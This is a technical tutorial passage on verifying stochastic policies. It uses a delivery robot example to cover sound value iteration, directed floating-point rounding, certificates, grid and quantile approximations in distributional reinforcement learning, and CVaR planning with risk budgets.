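| 1 | 1 | 7.32 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.26 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.45 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 2.24 | 2.29 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 2.248 | 2.258 | 20 | 20 |

An auditor who only needs H can stop after one round, because by then no upper value exceeds 20.

Interval iteration is sound but can be slow. For the stuck robot, each round shrinks the gap between the bounds by only one part in a billion. Quatmann and Katoen's sound value iteration speeds this up by using reasoning like that behind m / (1 − q) as it iterates. For the stuck state by itself, that formula gives exactly a billion after one step. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) gives an example with probabilities, a small chain on which interval iteration needs 682 rounds to reach a precision of 10⁻⁶ and sound value iteration needs one.

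*Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) runs ordinary value iteration, uses the result to guess an upper bound, and then proves the guess. A single update can be enough for the proof. If it raises no value, the guess is an upper bound, because value iteration from 0 can then never exceed it. For example, guesses of 2.3 for the pick-up point and 20 for the ditch pass the test, since the update lowers the pick-up point to 1 + 0.2 × 2.3 + 0.04 × 20 = 2.26 and leaves the ditch at 20.

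### Rounding errors

All these arguments assume exact arithmetic, but most model checkers use floating-point numbers, which have about 16 significant digits. By default the processor rounds each result to the nearest floating-point number, so a computed upper bound can end up slightly below the true value.

Processors can also round in a chosen direction. If a program always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, the bounds remain valid. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues built interval iteration this way in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) and proved it correct with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proof extends from the definition of an MDP to low-level code that a compiler turns into machine instructions.

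Problems in earlier work give good reason to verify the program. The published pseudocode of sound value iteration has an omission that shows up on only one of 78 benchmark models, and an existing implementation of interval iteration for expected rewards never converges on some inputs. The verified program was about as fast as its unverified counterparts on 49 benchmark problems with between one million and 100 million states.

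Their theorem guarantees that the true value lies between the two results, but not that the results get close together, because rounding can keep them apart. In the tests, the two results always came within 10⁻⁶ of each other. The program handles only probabilities of reaching a target, not expected costs, so it cannot compute H. It could still compute P(X > 20) for the audit if the auditor stores the accumulated cost in the state, up to a limit of 20.

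The forward computation can use directed rounding too. If the program rounds every product and sum down, the entries for completed runs and dead ends are never too high. Subtracting their total from 1 and rounding up then gives an upper bound on the undecided mass and the rounding loss combined. The rounding loss is usually far too small to matter, but it could affect the VaR at level 0.95, because the probability of a cost of at most 21 is below 0.95 by only about 90 times the spacing of floating-point numbers in that range.

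### Certificates

An auditor does not need to trust the program that computed a bound if someone else can check the bound. For example, one line of arithmetic shows that the figures 2.3 and 20 above are upper bounds, however the program found them. A proof that can be checked in this way is called a certificate. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) gives certificates for upper and lower bounds on both probabilities and expected costs.

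The test "no value goes up" is not enough to establish an upper bound on expected cost. Suppose the robot can park forever at no cost. A value of 0 for the parked state passes the test, but the mission is never completed, so the cost is infinite. The certificate of Chatterjee and colleagues therefore includes a second number for each state, an upper limit on the number of steps in the shortest route to the target. This number must be at least 1 more than the smallest such number among the possible next states. The pick-up point and the ditch can both have 1. The parked state's only next state is itself, so no finite number works, and the checker rejects any finite cost for it.

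Rounding can also invalidate a certificate. The exact expected remaining cost at the pick-up point is 2.25. If a program rounds this to 2.2499, the update raises it to 2.24998, which makes the certificate invalid. A bound with some slack, such as 2.3, remains valid despite small errors, but the slack shrinks as the iteration converges. Chatterjee and colleagues found that interval iteration with ordinary rounding produced many invalid certificates. Directed rounding reduced their number, and so did "smoothing", in which each new value is a weighted average of the old value and the update.

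Their checker uses exact fractions, and they proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL. Together, an exact algorithm and the best floating-point variant solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark problems. For models with up to 100,000 states, generating a certificate usually took less than a minute, and checking it took only a few seconds. The 27,856-state chain for bridge maintenance would be small enough to certify quickly. With more than ten million states, generation usually timed out at 15 minutes. Work on machine-checked methods for chains with costs continues, for example in *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* (2026), another Isabelle formalisation.

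A certificate applies to the chain the checker receives. Chatterjee and colleagues have not verified the step that builds this chain from a model description. For a learned policy, that step includes querying the neural network in every state, and a mistake there would produce a valid certificate for the wrong chain.

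## How grid and quantile approximations change a cost distribution

The forward computation produces the cost distribution for the initial state only, but a program that chooses actions needs one for every state. To compare the two roads, for example, it needs the distribution of the remaining delivery cost from the pick-up point. Distributional value iteration computes these distributions, and some reinforcement learning methods learn them during training. The learned distributions are available to an auditor along with the policy, but they are almost always approximations, and the approximation can change a distribution a great deal.

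### One distribution for every state

Write Z(s) for the cost still to come from state s until the mission is complete. Under a fixed policy, Z is 0 at a target, and in every other state

P(Z(s) = i) = Σ P(s, s′) · P(Z(s′) = i − r(s)).

This is the distributional Bellman equation, the earlier equation for F(s, i) rewritten for single costs. It mixes the next states' cost distributions in proportion to the states' probabilities and shifts the result by the cost of the step. For the short road, the cost from the pick-up point is 1 plus either 0 with probability 0.76, a fresh draw from the same cost distribution with probability 0.2, or 20 with probability 0.04.

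Elsayed-Aly and colleagues turn the equation into an algorithm. The program starts by assigning every state a cost of 0 with probability 1. In each round, it computes the right-hand side for every unfinished state and every available action, and keeps the distribution with the lowest mean for each state. It stops when no state's distribution changes by more than a threshold. Under a fixed policy, the program has no actions to compare, so it only mixes and shifts distributions. As in ordinary value iteration, the threshold does not bound the error. The mission must also succeed with probability 1, because a robot that parks forever at no cost would keep its starting value of 0.

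Storing these distributions exactly can take too much memory. Reinforcement learning usually discounts costs, multiplying a cost t steps ahead by γᵗ for some γ below 1, so different histories rarely have the same total. For example, if a fair coin decides whether each of 20 steps costs 0 or 1 and γ is 0.9, every sequence of tosses has a different total. That makes more than a million possible totals, compared with 21 without discounting. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, conclude from this exponential growth that approximation is unavoidable in general. Whole-number costs without discounting take less memory, but every state still needs its own list of probabilities. For a chain with 9.6 million states and total costs up to 50, that is nearly half a billion numbers.

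### Two ways to store a distribution

A categorical representation fixes m evenly spaced costs, called atoms, and stores a probability for each. The distance between neighbouring atoms is the stride. A quantile representation stores the positions of m atoms, each with probability 1/m.

An updated distribution rarely fits either format, so each update ends with a projection. If a cost lies a fraction f of the way from one grid atom to the next, the grid projection gives a share f of its probability to the upper atom and 1 − f to the lower one. Probability beyond either end of the grid goes to the atom at that end. The quantile projection puts the kth of m atoms at the smallest cost whose cumulative probability reaches (2k − 1)/(2m). With five atoms, these levels are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

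Bellemare, Dabney and Munos introduced the grid method in 2017 as part of C51, which set records on Atari video games. The projection was a heuristic at first, and *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* supplied convergence proofs a year later. Dabney and three co-authors published the quantile method in 2018. Unlike the grid method, it doesn't require knowing the range of costs in advance, but it was slower in Elsayed-Aly and colleagues' model checker. On a small robot model, going from 11 to 101 grid atoms raised the running time from 0.3 to 0.63 seconds, while going from 10 to 100 quantile atoms raised it from 0.9 to 5 seconds.

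### A coarse grid for the delivery robot

This example uses a grid with atoms at 0, 10, 20 and 30 and counts costs from the pick-up point, so they are 1 lower than for a whole delivery. The grid represents the ditch's cost of 20 exactly, because it falls on an atom. Each update at the pick-up point adds 1, a tenth of the stride between atoms, so the projection leaves 90% of each atom's probability in place and moves 10% up to the next atom.

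| Round | Cost 0 | Cost 10 | Cost 20 | Cost 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.846 | 0.112 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.836 | 0.113 | 0.045 | 0.006 |
| Limit | 0.834 | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.006 |

The limit can also be worked out by hand. For example, the probability p of cost 0 satisfies p = 0.9 × (0.76 + 0.2p), so p = 0.684 / 0.82 ≈ 0.834.

The mean of the limit is 2.248, almost exactly the true 2.25, but the probabilities are much less accurate. The grid gives a cost above 5 a probability of 0.166, about three times the true 0.050, because it moves a tenth of the probability of each low-cost attempt to a cost of 10. It gives a cost of 21 or more a probability of 0.006, about an eighth of the true 0.05, because most of the runs that end in the ditch on the first attempt count as 20 on the grid instead of 21.

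### Where the extra variance comes from

Splitting a cost between two atoms keeps its mean but turns a certain value into a gamble. With a stride of ς, the gamble has variance f(1 − f)ς², which is at most ς²/4. If v(s) is the variance that the projection adds in state s, the total excess satisfies

excess(s) = v(s) + Σ P(s, s′) · excess(s′).

So the excess at the start is the sum of v over the states a run visits, averaged over runs, and it is at most ς²/4 times the expected number of steps.

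At the pick-up point, f is 0.1 and v is 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9. The robot is there 1.25 times per delivery on average, so the grid should add 11.25 to the true variance of 19.31. The variance of the limit is 30.46, about 0.1 less than this sum, because the top atom can't spread any further.

Projection adds more spread on longer missions. In a corridor of 100 cells where every step costs 1 and nothing is random, the cost is exactly 100. On a grid with a stride of 10 that extends far enough, the computed cost is 10 times the number of successes in 100 independent trials with a success probability of 0.1. Its mean is 100, but its standard deviation is 30. The computed probability is about 20% for a cost above 120 and about 4% for a cost above 150. The policy carries no risk, so all of this spread comes from the projection.

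Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019) saw the same effect in a six-state chain in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. The grid method fitted the final reward well but overestimated the variance earlier in the chain. They attribute this to the way the method splits probability between atoms.

A finer grid helps, though less than the ς² suggests. A step with a cost c below the stride adds c(ς − c) to the variance. A step of cost 1 therefore adds ς − 1, so halving a large stride only about halves the excess. At a stride of 1 the excess disappears, because whole-number costs land on atoms. With discounting, a stride of 1 doesn't remove the excess, because multiplying by γ moves the atoms off the grid in every update.

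### Costs beyond the end of the grid

Even with a stride of 1, the grid is finite, and the projection moves any probability beyond the last atom back to it. Suppose the atoms are the integers from 0 to 10. The ditch then appears to cost 10, and the mean from the pick-up point falls from 2.25 to 1.69. If the ditch cost 20,000, the true mean would be 1,001.25, but the grid would still give 1.69.

Rowland and colleagues give an example without discounting in which the approximation leads to the wrong decision. One action gives an exponentially distributed reward with mean 1. The other gives 1.85 minus such a reward, so its mean is 0.85. (The paper's printed density for the second reward has a sign error.) A grid with atoms at 0, 1 and 2 cuts off the first reward's long upper tail, which lowers its mean to 0.86, and the second reward's long lower tail, which raises its mean to 1.01. A program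 that relies on the grid therefore picks the worse action. The quantile method makes the same mistake because its atoms miss the tails.

If the last atom of a settled grid holds more than a negligible share of the probability, the grid is probably too short.

### How quantiles lose the ditch

With five quantile atoms, the cost from the pick-up point settles after two updates at 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2. Before projection, one more update gives a cost of 1 with probability 0.76, 2 with 0.16, 3 with 0.04 and 21 with 0.04. The cumulative probability at a cost of 2 is already 0.92, above the highest quantile level of 0.9, so the projection discards the costs of 3 and 21 and returns the same five atoms.

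| From the pick-up point | True | Grid 0, 10, 20, 30 | Five quantile atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.25 | 2.248 | 1.2 |
| Variance | 19.31 | 30.46 | 0.16 |
| P(cost above 5) | 0.050 | 0.166 | 0 |
| P(cost of 21 or more) | 0.050 | 0.006 | 0 |
| CVaR at 0.9 | 12.1 | 15.9 | 2 |

A quantile approximation with m atoms drops a high-cost outcome whose probability after an update is at most 1/(2m), because the highest quantile level is 1 − 1/(2m). With five atoms, the limit is 10%. Representing an event with a probability of one in a million takes more than 500,000 atoms.

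The rule applies to each update separately, so the approximation can drop even a likely event. Suppose the robot crosses a corridor of 100 cells, with a 1% chance of a fall in each, and each fall adds 20 to the cost. About 63% of runs include at least one fall, and falls raise the mean cost by 20. With 50 atoms or fewer, the distribution for the last cell leaves out the fall, since 1% is not above the limit. The update for the previous cell starts from this distribution and adds another 1% chance of a fall, which is also lost. This repeats back to the first cell, where the computed distribution puts all its probability on a cost of 100.

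On the short road, the result also depends on the starting values when the program uses 8 to 12 atoms. A single attempt ends in the ditch with probability 0.04, so a program that starts from costs of 0 needs at least 13 atoms to register the ditch. If one atom already represents the ditch, 8 atoms are enough, because the 0.2 probability of another attempt helps to keep that atom there. For example, ten atoms that start at 0 give the ditch a probability of 0, while ten that start at high costs give it a probability of 0.1. Both runs settle completely, so neither shows any sign of a problem.

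### Error bounds with and without discounting

The standard theory rules out such double solutions by discounting. An update is a contraction if it always brings two candidate solutions closer together by a fixed factor, in which case repeated updates lead to the same limit from any start. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* proves this for the grid, with a factor of √γ. It uses the Cramér distance, which is the square root of the integral of (F₁ − F₂)², where F₁ and F₂ are the cumulative distributions. If all returns lie within the grid, the limit satisfies

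(Cramér distance to the true distribution)² ≤ ς / (1 − γ).

If a probability of at most q lies outside the grid, and no more than δ beyond it, the numerator becomes ς + 2q²δ. According to *Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2024), adding enough atoms brings the limit as close to the true distribution as desired.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the sum 1 + γ + γ² + …, which appears because every update adds a projection error that each later update shrinks by a factor of γ. With a stride of 10 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1,000, although the squared distance between two distributions on the interval from 0 to 30 cannot exceed 30. Rowland and colleagues proved a sharper bound of γ / (2(1 − γ)(K − 1)) on the average error in the K − 1 numbers that describe a grid distribution with K atoms. Guaranteeing an average error of 0.01 at γ = 0.99 still takes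 almost 5,000 atoms. Their bound for quantiles is worse, with (1 − γ)² in the denominator. Mission costs are undiscounted, so γ is 1 and all these bounds are infinite.

Missions need a different argument, and Marthe and colleagues give one for problems that end after a fixed number of steps, H. They measure error by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. It equals the area between the two cumulative distributions. If all returns lie in an interval of length Δ, each quantile projection moves the distribution by at most Δ/(2m). Mixing and shifting never increase the distance, so the total error is at most HΔ/(2m). In their test on a 70-step chain with 1,000 atoms, this bound was about twice the actual error.

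The same reasoning works if the mission has no fixed length but finishes with probability 1. Let e(s) be the distance by which the projection moves the settled distribution in state s, and d(s) the total error there. Then

d(s) ≤ e(s) + Σ P(s, s′) · d(s′),

so the error at the start is at most the average sum of e over the states that a run visits. A lemma by Rowland and colleagues limits e to half a stride on a grid that is long enough. The error is therefore at most ς/2 times the expected number of steps, which takes over the role of 1/(1 − γ). On the short road, a run takes 1.3 steps from the pick-up point on average, so the guaranteed error is 6.5.

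A program can do better by measuring e(s) directly, since it has the distribution before and after each projection:

| | Grid 0, 10, 20, 30 | Five quantile atoms |
|---|---|---|
| e at the pick-up point | 1.80 | 0.84 |
| Guaranteed error (1.25 visits) | 2.25 | 1.05 |
| Actual error | 1.91 | 1.05 |

This measured bound also covers clipping and lost tails. If the ditch cost 20,000 and the grid ended at 10, e would be 19,990 in the ditch. At 0.05 visits per run, this error would add about 1,000 to the bound.

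If the Wasserstein distance between the exact and approximate cost distributions is at most ε, their means differ by at most ε and their CVaRs at level α by at most ε/(1 − α). But a small distance still allows a large error in the probability of exceeding a fixed limit. For example, suppose 5% of runs cost more than 20, including 4% that cost exactly 21. If an approximation moves those 4% down to 20, the Wasserstein distance from the original distribution is only 0.04, but the probability of a cost above 20 falls from 5% to 1%.

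VaR has a similar weakness, and adding atoms doesn't always cure it. Rowland and colleagues show that for every number of atoms there is a model in which one of the quantiles is wrong by a fixed amount. Here is a version with five atoms and costs:

- With probability 0.51 the robot goes to a place where the rest of the mission costs 0 with probability 0.91 and 1 with 0.09.
- With probability 0.49 it goes to a place where the rest costs 2 with probability 0.91 and 1 with 0.09.

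The true median is 1, because the probability of a cost of 0 is only 0.464. But in both places, the cost of 1 is too rare for five atoms to represent. The computed probability of a cost of 0 is therefore 0.51, which makes the computed median 0. With more atoms, the same construction with smaller probabilities still gives an error of 1 in the median. This doesn't contradict the bounds above, because the average error over all quantiles does shrink.

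### Statistics that need no approximation

Some properties of the cost can be computed exactly without storing its distribution. The mean is one example, because a state's mean cost depends only on the step cost and the mean costs of the next states. Rowland and colleagues call a set of statistics Bellman closed if its values in a state can be computed this way, from the step cost and the same statistics in the next states.

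The mean and variance together are also Bellman closed. If M is the mean of Z² at the pick-up point and Y is the cost that remains after one attempt, then Z = 1 + Y and M = 1 + 2E(Y) + E(Y²). The mean of Y is 1.25 and the mean of Y² is 0.2M + 0.04 × 400, so M = 24.375. Subtracting the squared mean, 2.25², gives the exact variance, 19.3125. An auditor can check a grid by comparing its variance with this value, and a computed variance of 30.46 means the stride is too large.

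Medians don't have this property. Suppose the robot goes to place A with probability 0.55 and to place B with probability 0.45, and the median remaining cost is 0 at A and 4 at B. If A always costs 0 and B always costs 4, the overall median is 0. If A instead costs 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4, its median is still 0, but the overall median is now 4. So the medians at A and B don't determine the overall median. *Bellman Unbiasedness* (2024) proves that adding a finite set of other statistics can't make quantiles Bellman closed. It also shows that the maximum and minimum are Bellman closed, although the maximum isn't useful on the short road, where it is infinite.

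Rowland and colleagues prove that, with discounting, the moments (the means of Z, Z², Z³ and so on) are the only statistics of the form E[h(Z)] that form finite Bellman closed sets, up to linear combinations. A grid also stores numbers of this form, but they are not moments, so the grid cannot be exact in general. It gets the mean right only because the mean is a linear combination of those numbers, as long as no probability lies beyond the ends of the grid.

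Without discounting, the list also includes exponentials, because E[exp(λ(r + Z))] equals exp(λr) times E[exp(λZ)]. They give a risk measure called exponential utility, (1/λ) log E[exp(λZ)]. For costs, it puts more weight on high-cost outcomes as λ grows, and it approaches the mean as λ approaches 0. At λ = 0.1, the short road scores 4.04 from the pick-up point and the long road scores 3, so this measure already favours the long road. Marthe and colleagues note that neither quantiles nor CVaR are known to belong to any Bellman closed set, so anyone who wants them has to compute or approximate the distribution.

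Exact moments can still bound a tail probability. By Cantelli's inequality, a cost with variance σ² exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most σ²/(σ² + t²). For a cost of 21 or more from the pick-up point, t is 18.75 and the bound is 5.2%, close to the true 5%. The bound is nearly tight here because the costs form two clusters, one low and one high. For a cost of 6 or more, the bound is 58%, which is correct but too loose to be useful.

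*Robust Probabilistic Model Checking with Continuous Reward Domains* criticises grids for blurring peaks that lie close together and understating isolated high-cost outcomes, and quantile methods for missing peaks and tails. It instead fits a smooth curve to the distribution's moments, and each additional moment requires solving one more system of linear equations. The curve matches the chosen moments closely, but a few moments do not determine the probability of exceeding a cost limit, so an audit would still need a bound on the error in that probability.

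### Planning for a risk measure

Choosing a policy is harder than evaluating one. Marthe and colleagues prove that dynamic programming can exactly optimise only the mean and exponential utilities, even if it keeps the whole distribution for every state. For CVaR, the best action can depend on the cost accumulated so far in the run, which the current state does not include.

Elsayed-Aly and colleagues therefore add the b in their CVaR formula to the state as a budget, which each step reduces by its cost. For a fixed starting budget b, the program only has to minimise the expected overrun, E[max(X − b, 0)]. It tries a grid of starting budgets and keeps the one with the lowest CVaR. On the grid with obstacles, using 101 possible budgets made the model about a hundred times larger and raised the running time to more than four hours.

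The budget grid introduces another approximation, because the algorithm rounds the remaining budget down after every step. In the obstacle model, budgets are 6 apart, so a step of cost 1 reduces the budget by 6. If an ordinary move takes one unit of time, even the largest budget, 600, runs out after 100 steps, although the mean cost of a journey is about 400. Once the budget is 0, minimising the overrun is the same as minimising the mean, which may partly explain why the policies for the mean and for CVaR gave such similar results. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues prove that the loss in CVaR shrinks in proportion to the distance between budgets. The rounding disappears when costs are whole numbers and budgets are 1 apart.

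For an audit, the budget is simply a finite memory in the induced chain, which must use the same rounding rule as the policy.

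## Auditing a policy with an approximate distribution

In an audit, the auditor compares a computed probability with a limit. If the probability comes from an approximate distribution, its error can cause a false pass, where the auditor accepts a policy that violates the requirement, or a false alarm, where the auditor rejects a policy that meets it. If the auditor knows that the computed probability p is off by at most d, the policy certainly passes when p + d is within the limit and certainly fails when p − d is above it. Otherwise the audit is undecided.

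The grid with atoms at 0, 10, 20 and 30 produces both kinds of mistake for the short road. Costs here count from the pick-up point:

| Requirement | True probability | Probability on the grid | Verdict from the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 21 or more in at most 1% of runs | 5.0% | 0.6% | Pass (false pass) |
| Cost above 5 in at most 10% of runs | 5.0% | 16.6% | Fail (false alarm) |

The policy and the grid are the same in both rows, so an auditor can't correct for the grid by assuming that it always errs on the safe side. The five quantile atoms give a probability of 0 in both rows, which is a false pass in the first and a correct pass in the second. The second row passes only because the distribution no longer includes the ditch.

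False alarms also raise costs, since a company that gives up the short road because of the second row pays 0.75 more per delivery on average.

### Errors in five case studies

Elsayed-Aly and colleagues measured the error of approximate distributions on five planning problems. They used distributional value iteration, on a grid of 201 costs, to compute one policy that minimizes the mean cost and one that minimizes CVaR. Then they built each policy's induced Markov chain and ran the forward computation on it to get a reference distribution.

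In the betting game, a player with 5 coins bets up to 5 of them in each of ten rounds. In the treasure hunt, a submarine searches for at most 15 steps. The obstacle and energy problems are grids on which a robot sometimes moves in the wrong direction, and the drone flies over a road network with the help of a human operator. The errors are percentages of the reference values:

| Problem | Stride | Policy for the mean: error in mean | Policy for the mean: CVaR on the grid (error) | Policy for CVaR: CVaR on the grid (error) |
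|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting game | 0.5 | 0.0% | 98.0 (0.0%) | 92.2 (0.0%) |
| Treasure hunt | 4 | 0.0% | 474.6 (0.33%) | 458.6 (0.32%) |
| Obstacles | 3 | 0.01% | 479.2 (1.95%) | 478.4 (2.00%) |
| Drone | 2.5 | 0.2% | 168.8 (0.47%) | 169.1 (0.01%) |
| Energy | 2.5 | 0.17% | 382.0 (0.47%) | 380.9 (0.33%) |

The betting game has no visible error because its whole-number costs all fall on the grid. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues attribute the larger errors in the last three problems to their larger strides, but the treasure hunt has the largest stride and a much smaller CVaR error than the obstacle problem. The number of steps explains the errors better. In the treasure hunt, a step of cost 5 on a grid with a stride of 4 adds 3 to the variance, so 15 steps add at most 45. In the obstacle problem, a step of cost 1 on a grid with a stride of 3 adds only 2, but a journey costs about 400. If most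 moves cost 1, the grid can add about 800 to the variance, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 28. In units of cost, the CVaR error is about 9 for the obstacle problem, or three strides, and 1.6 for the treasure hunt, less than half a stride.

Some error would remain even with a finer grid. With a stride of 1, the same program still had errors of up to 0.8% in the mean and 1.2% in the CVaR on benchmark chains. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues attribute these mainly to the program stopping before the values had converged. The projection itself preserves the mean, so the errors in the mean for the drone and energy problems probably have the same cause or come from costs beyond the end of the grid.

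The references are also approximate. They come from a forward computation with ε = 10⁻³ for the obstacle and energy problems and ε = 10⁻⁵ for the others. The error of the reference CVaR is bounded by ε · H / (1 − α), where H is at least the mean cost from the start. At level 0.9, this bound is at least 4 for the obstacles and 1.8 for the energy problem, where it is as large as the whole error in the table. The actual truncation error is probably smaller.

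This estimate depends on the level α, but neither version of the paper states which α it used for the CVaR figures. The examples in the text use 0.7 and 0.9. At 0.7, the two bounds shrink to about 1.3 and 0.6. The missing value may be in the property files that Elsayed-Aly and colleagues publish with their models.

### Small errors and wrong verdicts

The drone problem shows that errors of half a percent can reverse a comparison between policies. On the grid, the policy optimised for the mean has a CVaR of 168.8, lower than the 169.1 of the policy optimised for CVaR. The forward computation gives 169.6 for the first policy and still gives 169.1 for the second, so the policy optimised for CVaR is better. If a requirement limited the CVaR to 169.3, the policy optimised for the mean would falsely pass on its grid value.

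The errors for the obstacle and energy problems are published without signs. The policy optimized for CVaR is better unless the grid understates its CVaR and overstates that of the policy optimized for the mean. This is unlikely, because the two errors in each pair probably have the same sign.

An accurate mean and CVaR are also little evidence that the probability of exceeding a limit is accurate. The coarse grid for the delivery robot has a mean of 2.248 instead of 2.25, an error below 0.1%, but still gives the wrong verdict on both requirements. The mean is an average over all runs and CVaR an average over a tail, so the errors from moving probability up and down to grid points largely cancel. The error in the probability of exceeding a limit depends only on how much probability the grid moves across that limit.

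Elsayed-Aly and colleagues varied the number of atoms on smaller versions of the problems and plotted the Cramér distance between the computed distribution and a reference with ε = 10⁻⁵. The distance approached 0 as the number of atoms grew, for both grids and quantiles. With a 101-atom grid, the treasure hunt stayed further from the reference than the other problems because its atoms were 8 apart.

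The Cramér distance does limit the error at a threshold if all costs and atoms are whole numbers. An error of h in the cumulative probability at one whole number persists until the next, so the distance is at least h. A distance of 0.002 therefore guarantees that every threshold probability is correct to within 0.2 percentage points. However, the auditor needs the reference to calculate the distance, and could use it to reach the verdict directly. The threshold of 0.01 at which the program stopped in the five case studies can't replace the distance because it doesn't bound the error.

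It makes sense to find a policy with the approximate distribution and then judge it with the induced chain, wherever the chain is small enough. Even the half hour that the obstacle problem takes is worth spending on a policy that will be in service for months.

### Policies with a risk budget

Policies that minimise CVaR need more care, because they depend on the remaining budget. The budget comes from the formula for CVaR as a minimum over b, which *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (2014) credits to Rockafellar and Uryasev. When the policy is also free, it becomes

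lowest CVaR = min over b of { b + [lowest possible E(max(X − b, 0))] / (1 − α) }.

Whether a given action lowers the expected overrun depends on how much of the budget is left.

Suppose a level crossing between the depot and the pick-up point is closed for one delivery in ten, and waiting there costs 5. The robot then reaches the pick-up point at a total cost of 6 instead of 1. At level 0.9, three policies compare as follows:

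| Policy | CVaR at 0.9 | P(X > 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the long road | 9 | 0 |
| Always the short road | 15.1 | 5% |
| Long road if the crossing was open, short road if it was closed | 8.25 | 0.5% |

The third policy is the best possible. With a budget of 4, a robot that found the crossing open has 3 left, exactly enough for the long road. A robot that had to wait has already exceeded the budget, so its delivery falls in the worst tenth whatever happens next. Every further unit of cost counts in full towards the average of that tenth, so the road with the lower mean is better. Some users may not want a robot that takes more risk when it is late, and they could not detect this behaviour from the CVaR figure alone.

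If an auditor leaves the budget out of the chain's state, the chain has a single pick-up point, and the auditor has to assign one road to it. The computed probability of a cost above 20 is then either 0 or 5%, depending on the road, and both are wrong. Under a limit of 1%, the 5% figure would be a false alarm. The chain therefore has to be defined on pairs of state and remaining budget.

The program also has to try many starting budgets. For a fixed policy, the expression in braces is convex in b, so it has no separate local minima, but it can have several when the policy changes with b. In the original delivery problem at level 0.375, starting budgets of 2 and 4 both give a CVaR of 4, the first with the short road and the second with the long one, while a budget of 3 gives 4.6. In a larger problem, a purely downhill search could stop at a local minimum that isn't the lowest.

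Tracking the budget slows planning. On a small version of the energy problem with 101 cost atoms, going from 11 to 101 budgets raised the running time from 7.8 to 78.6 seconds. With 1,000 quantile atoms, it rose from 477 to 5,163 seconds. More budgets generally led to policies with a lower CVaR, partly because there were more starting budgets to choose from, according to Elsayed-Aly and colleagues.

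Checking the finished policy takes much less time. In the full obstacle problem, the forward computation took 1,673 seconds for the policy with a budget and 1,838 for the one without. The chain starts from a single budget and probably reaches only a small part of the enlarged model.

### How the rounding of the budget adds up

If neighbouring budgets are ς apart, a step of cost r from budget b leads to the budget

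b′ = ς × ⌊max(0, b − r) / ς⌋,

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues claim that the resulting loss in CVaR is of order ς. The proof in the extended version considers a single update. Rounding lowers the budget by less than ς, so the expected overrun rises by less than ς, and after division by 1 − α the effect on CVaR is less than ς / (1 − α).

But a run rounds at every step. After k steps, the recorded budget can be almost kς too low. A bound for the whole run needs one more argument. Lowering the budget by less than ς raises the lowest possible expected overrun by less than ς, and a run incurs this at most once per step. If the best policy takes n steps on average, the expected overrun therefore grows by at most nς. The best starting budget may also lie between two available ones, which costs up to another ς. If everything else is exact,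 the total loss in CVaR is at most

ς + nς / (1 − α).

The claim still holds because n doesn't depend on ς, but the factor in front of ς grows with the length of the mission. In the obstacle problem, budgets are 6 apart. At level 0.9, one rounding contributes up to 60 to the bound, and a journey of 400 steps contributes up to 24,000. The cost grid ends at 600, so the bound is useless there. Even 60 is far more than the 0.8 difference between the two policies' CVaRs.

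Actual losses can be much smaller, because a larger starting budget can make up for the budget lost to rounding. In the level-crossing example, suppose budgets are spaced 5 apart. A robot that starts with 5 has 0 left after leaving the depot and always takes the short road. A robot that starts with 10 has 5 left if the crossing is open and 0 if it had to wait, so it acts exactly as it would under the best policy. This works as long as rounding reduces the budget by about the same amount in every run.

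The published results are consistent with this explanation. The gain from optimising CVaR was clearest in the betting game, where budgets are 1 apart and rounding has no effect, and in the treasure hunt, where runs are short. It almost disappeared in the three longer missions. That could also be because those problems offer little to gain, and only a run with finer budgets could distinguish the two explanations. Exact budgets for the obstacles would need 601 values, and planning would take about 25 hours instead of four if the running time keeps growing in proportion to the number of values.

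### A method that no finer grid can repair

Another popular method tracks a risk level instead of a budget. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) uses a different formula for CVaR, the highest mean that an adversary can reach by reweighting the outcomes. For the average over the worst half, for instance, the adversary may at most double the probability of any outcome. The reweighting can happen one step at a time. For the worst half overall, each next state receives its own tail share, which may be larger or smaller than one half. According to *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025), the risk level after several steps is the initial level times all the weights so far. A program can then search for the best action for each combination of state and tail share.

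*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that this method can fail to find the best policy however fine the grid of risk levels is, contrary to earlier work, which held that a fine enough grid was sufficient. The method assumes a saddle point, meaning that it makes no difference whether the policy or the adversary commits first, but this assumption can be false.

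In a small example of what goes wrong, the robot can take a safe job with a cost of 15 or enter a lottery. The lottery uses a fair coin to send the robot either to place A, where the remaining cost is 8, or to place B. At B, it can accept a cost of 16 or flip a second fair coin, which makes the cost either 0 or 24. The aim is to minimize the average cost over the worst half of runs.

If the robot accepts the cost of 16 at B, the worst half consists of all runs through B, with an average cost of 16. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the runs with a cost of 24 and half of those with a cost of 8, and the average is again 16. Choosing between the two at random doesn't lower this average. The safe job is therefore better, with an average of 15.

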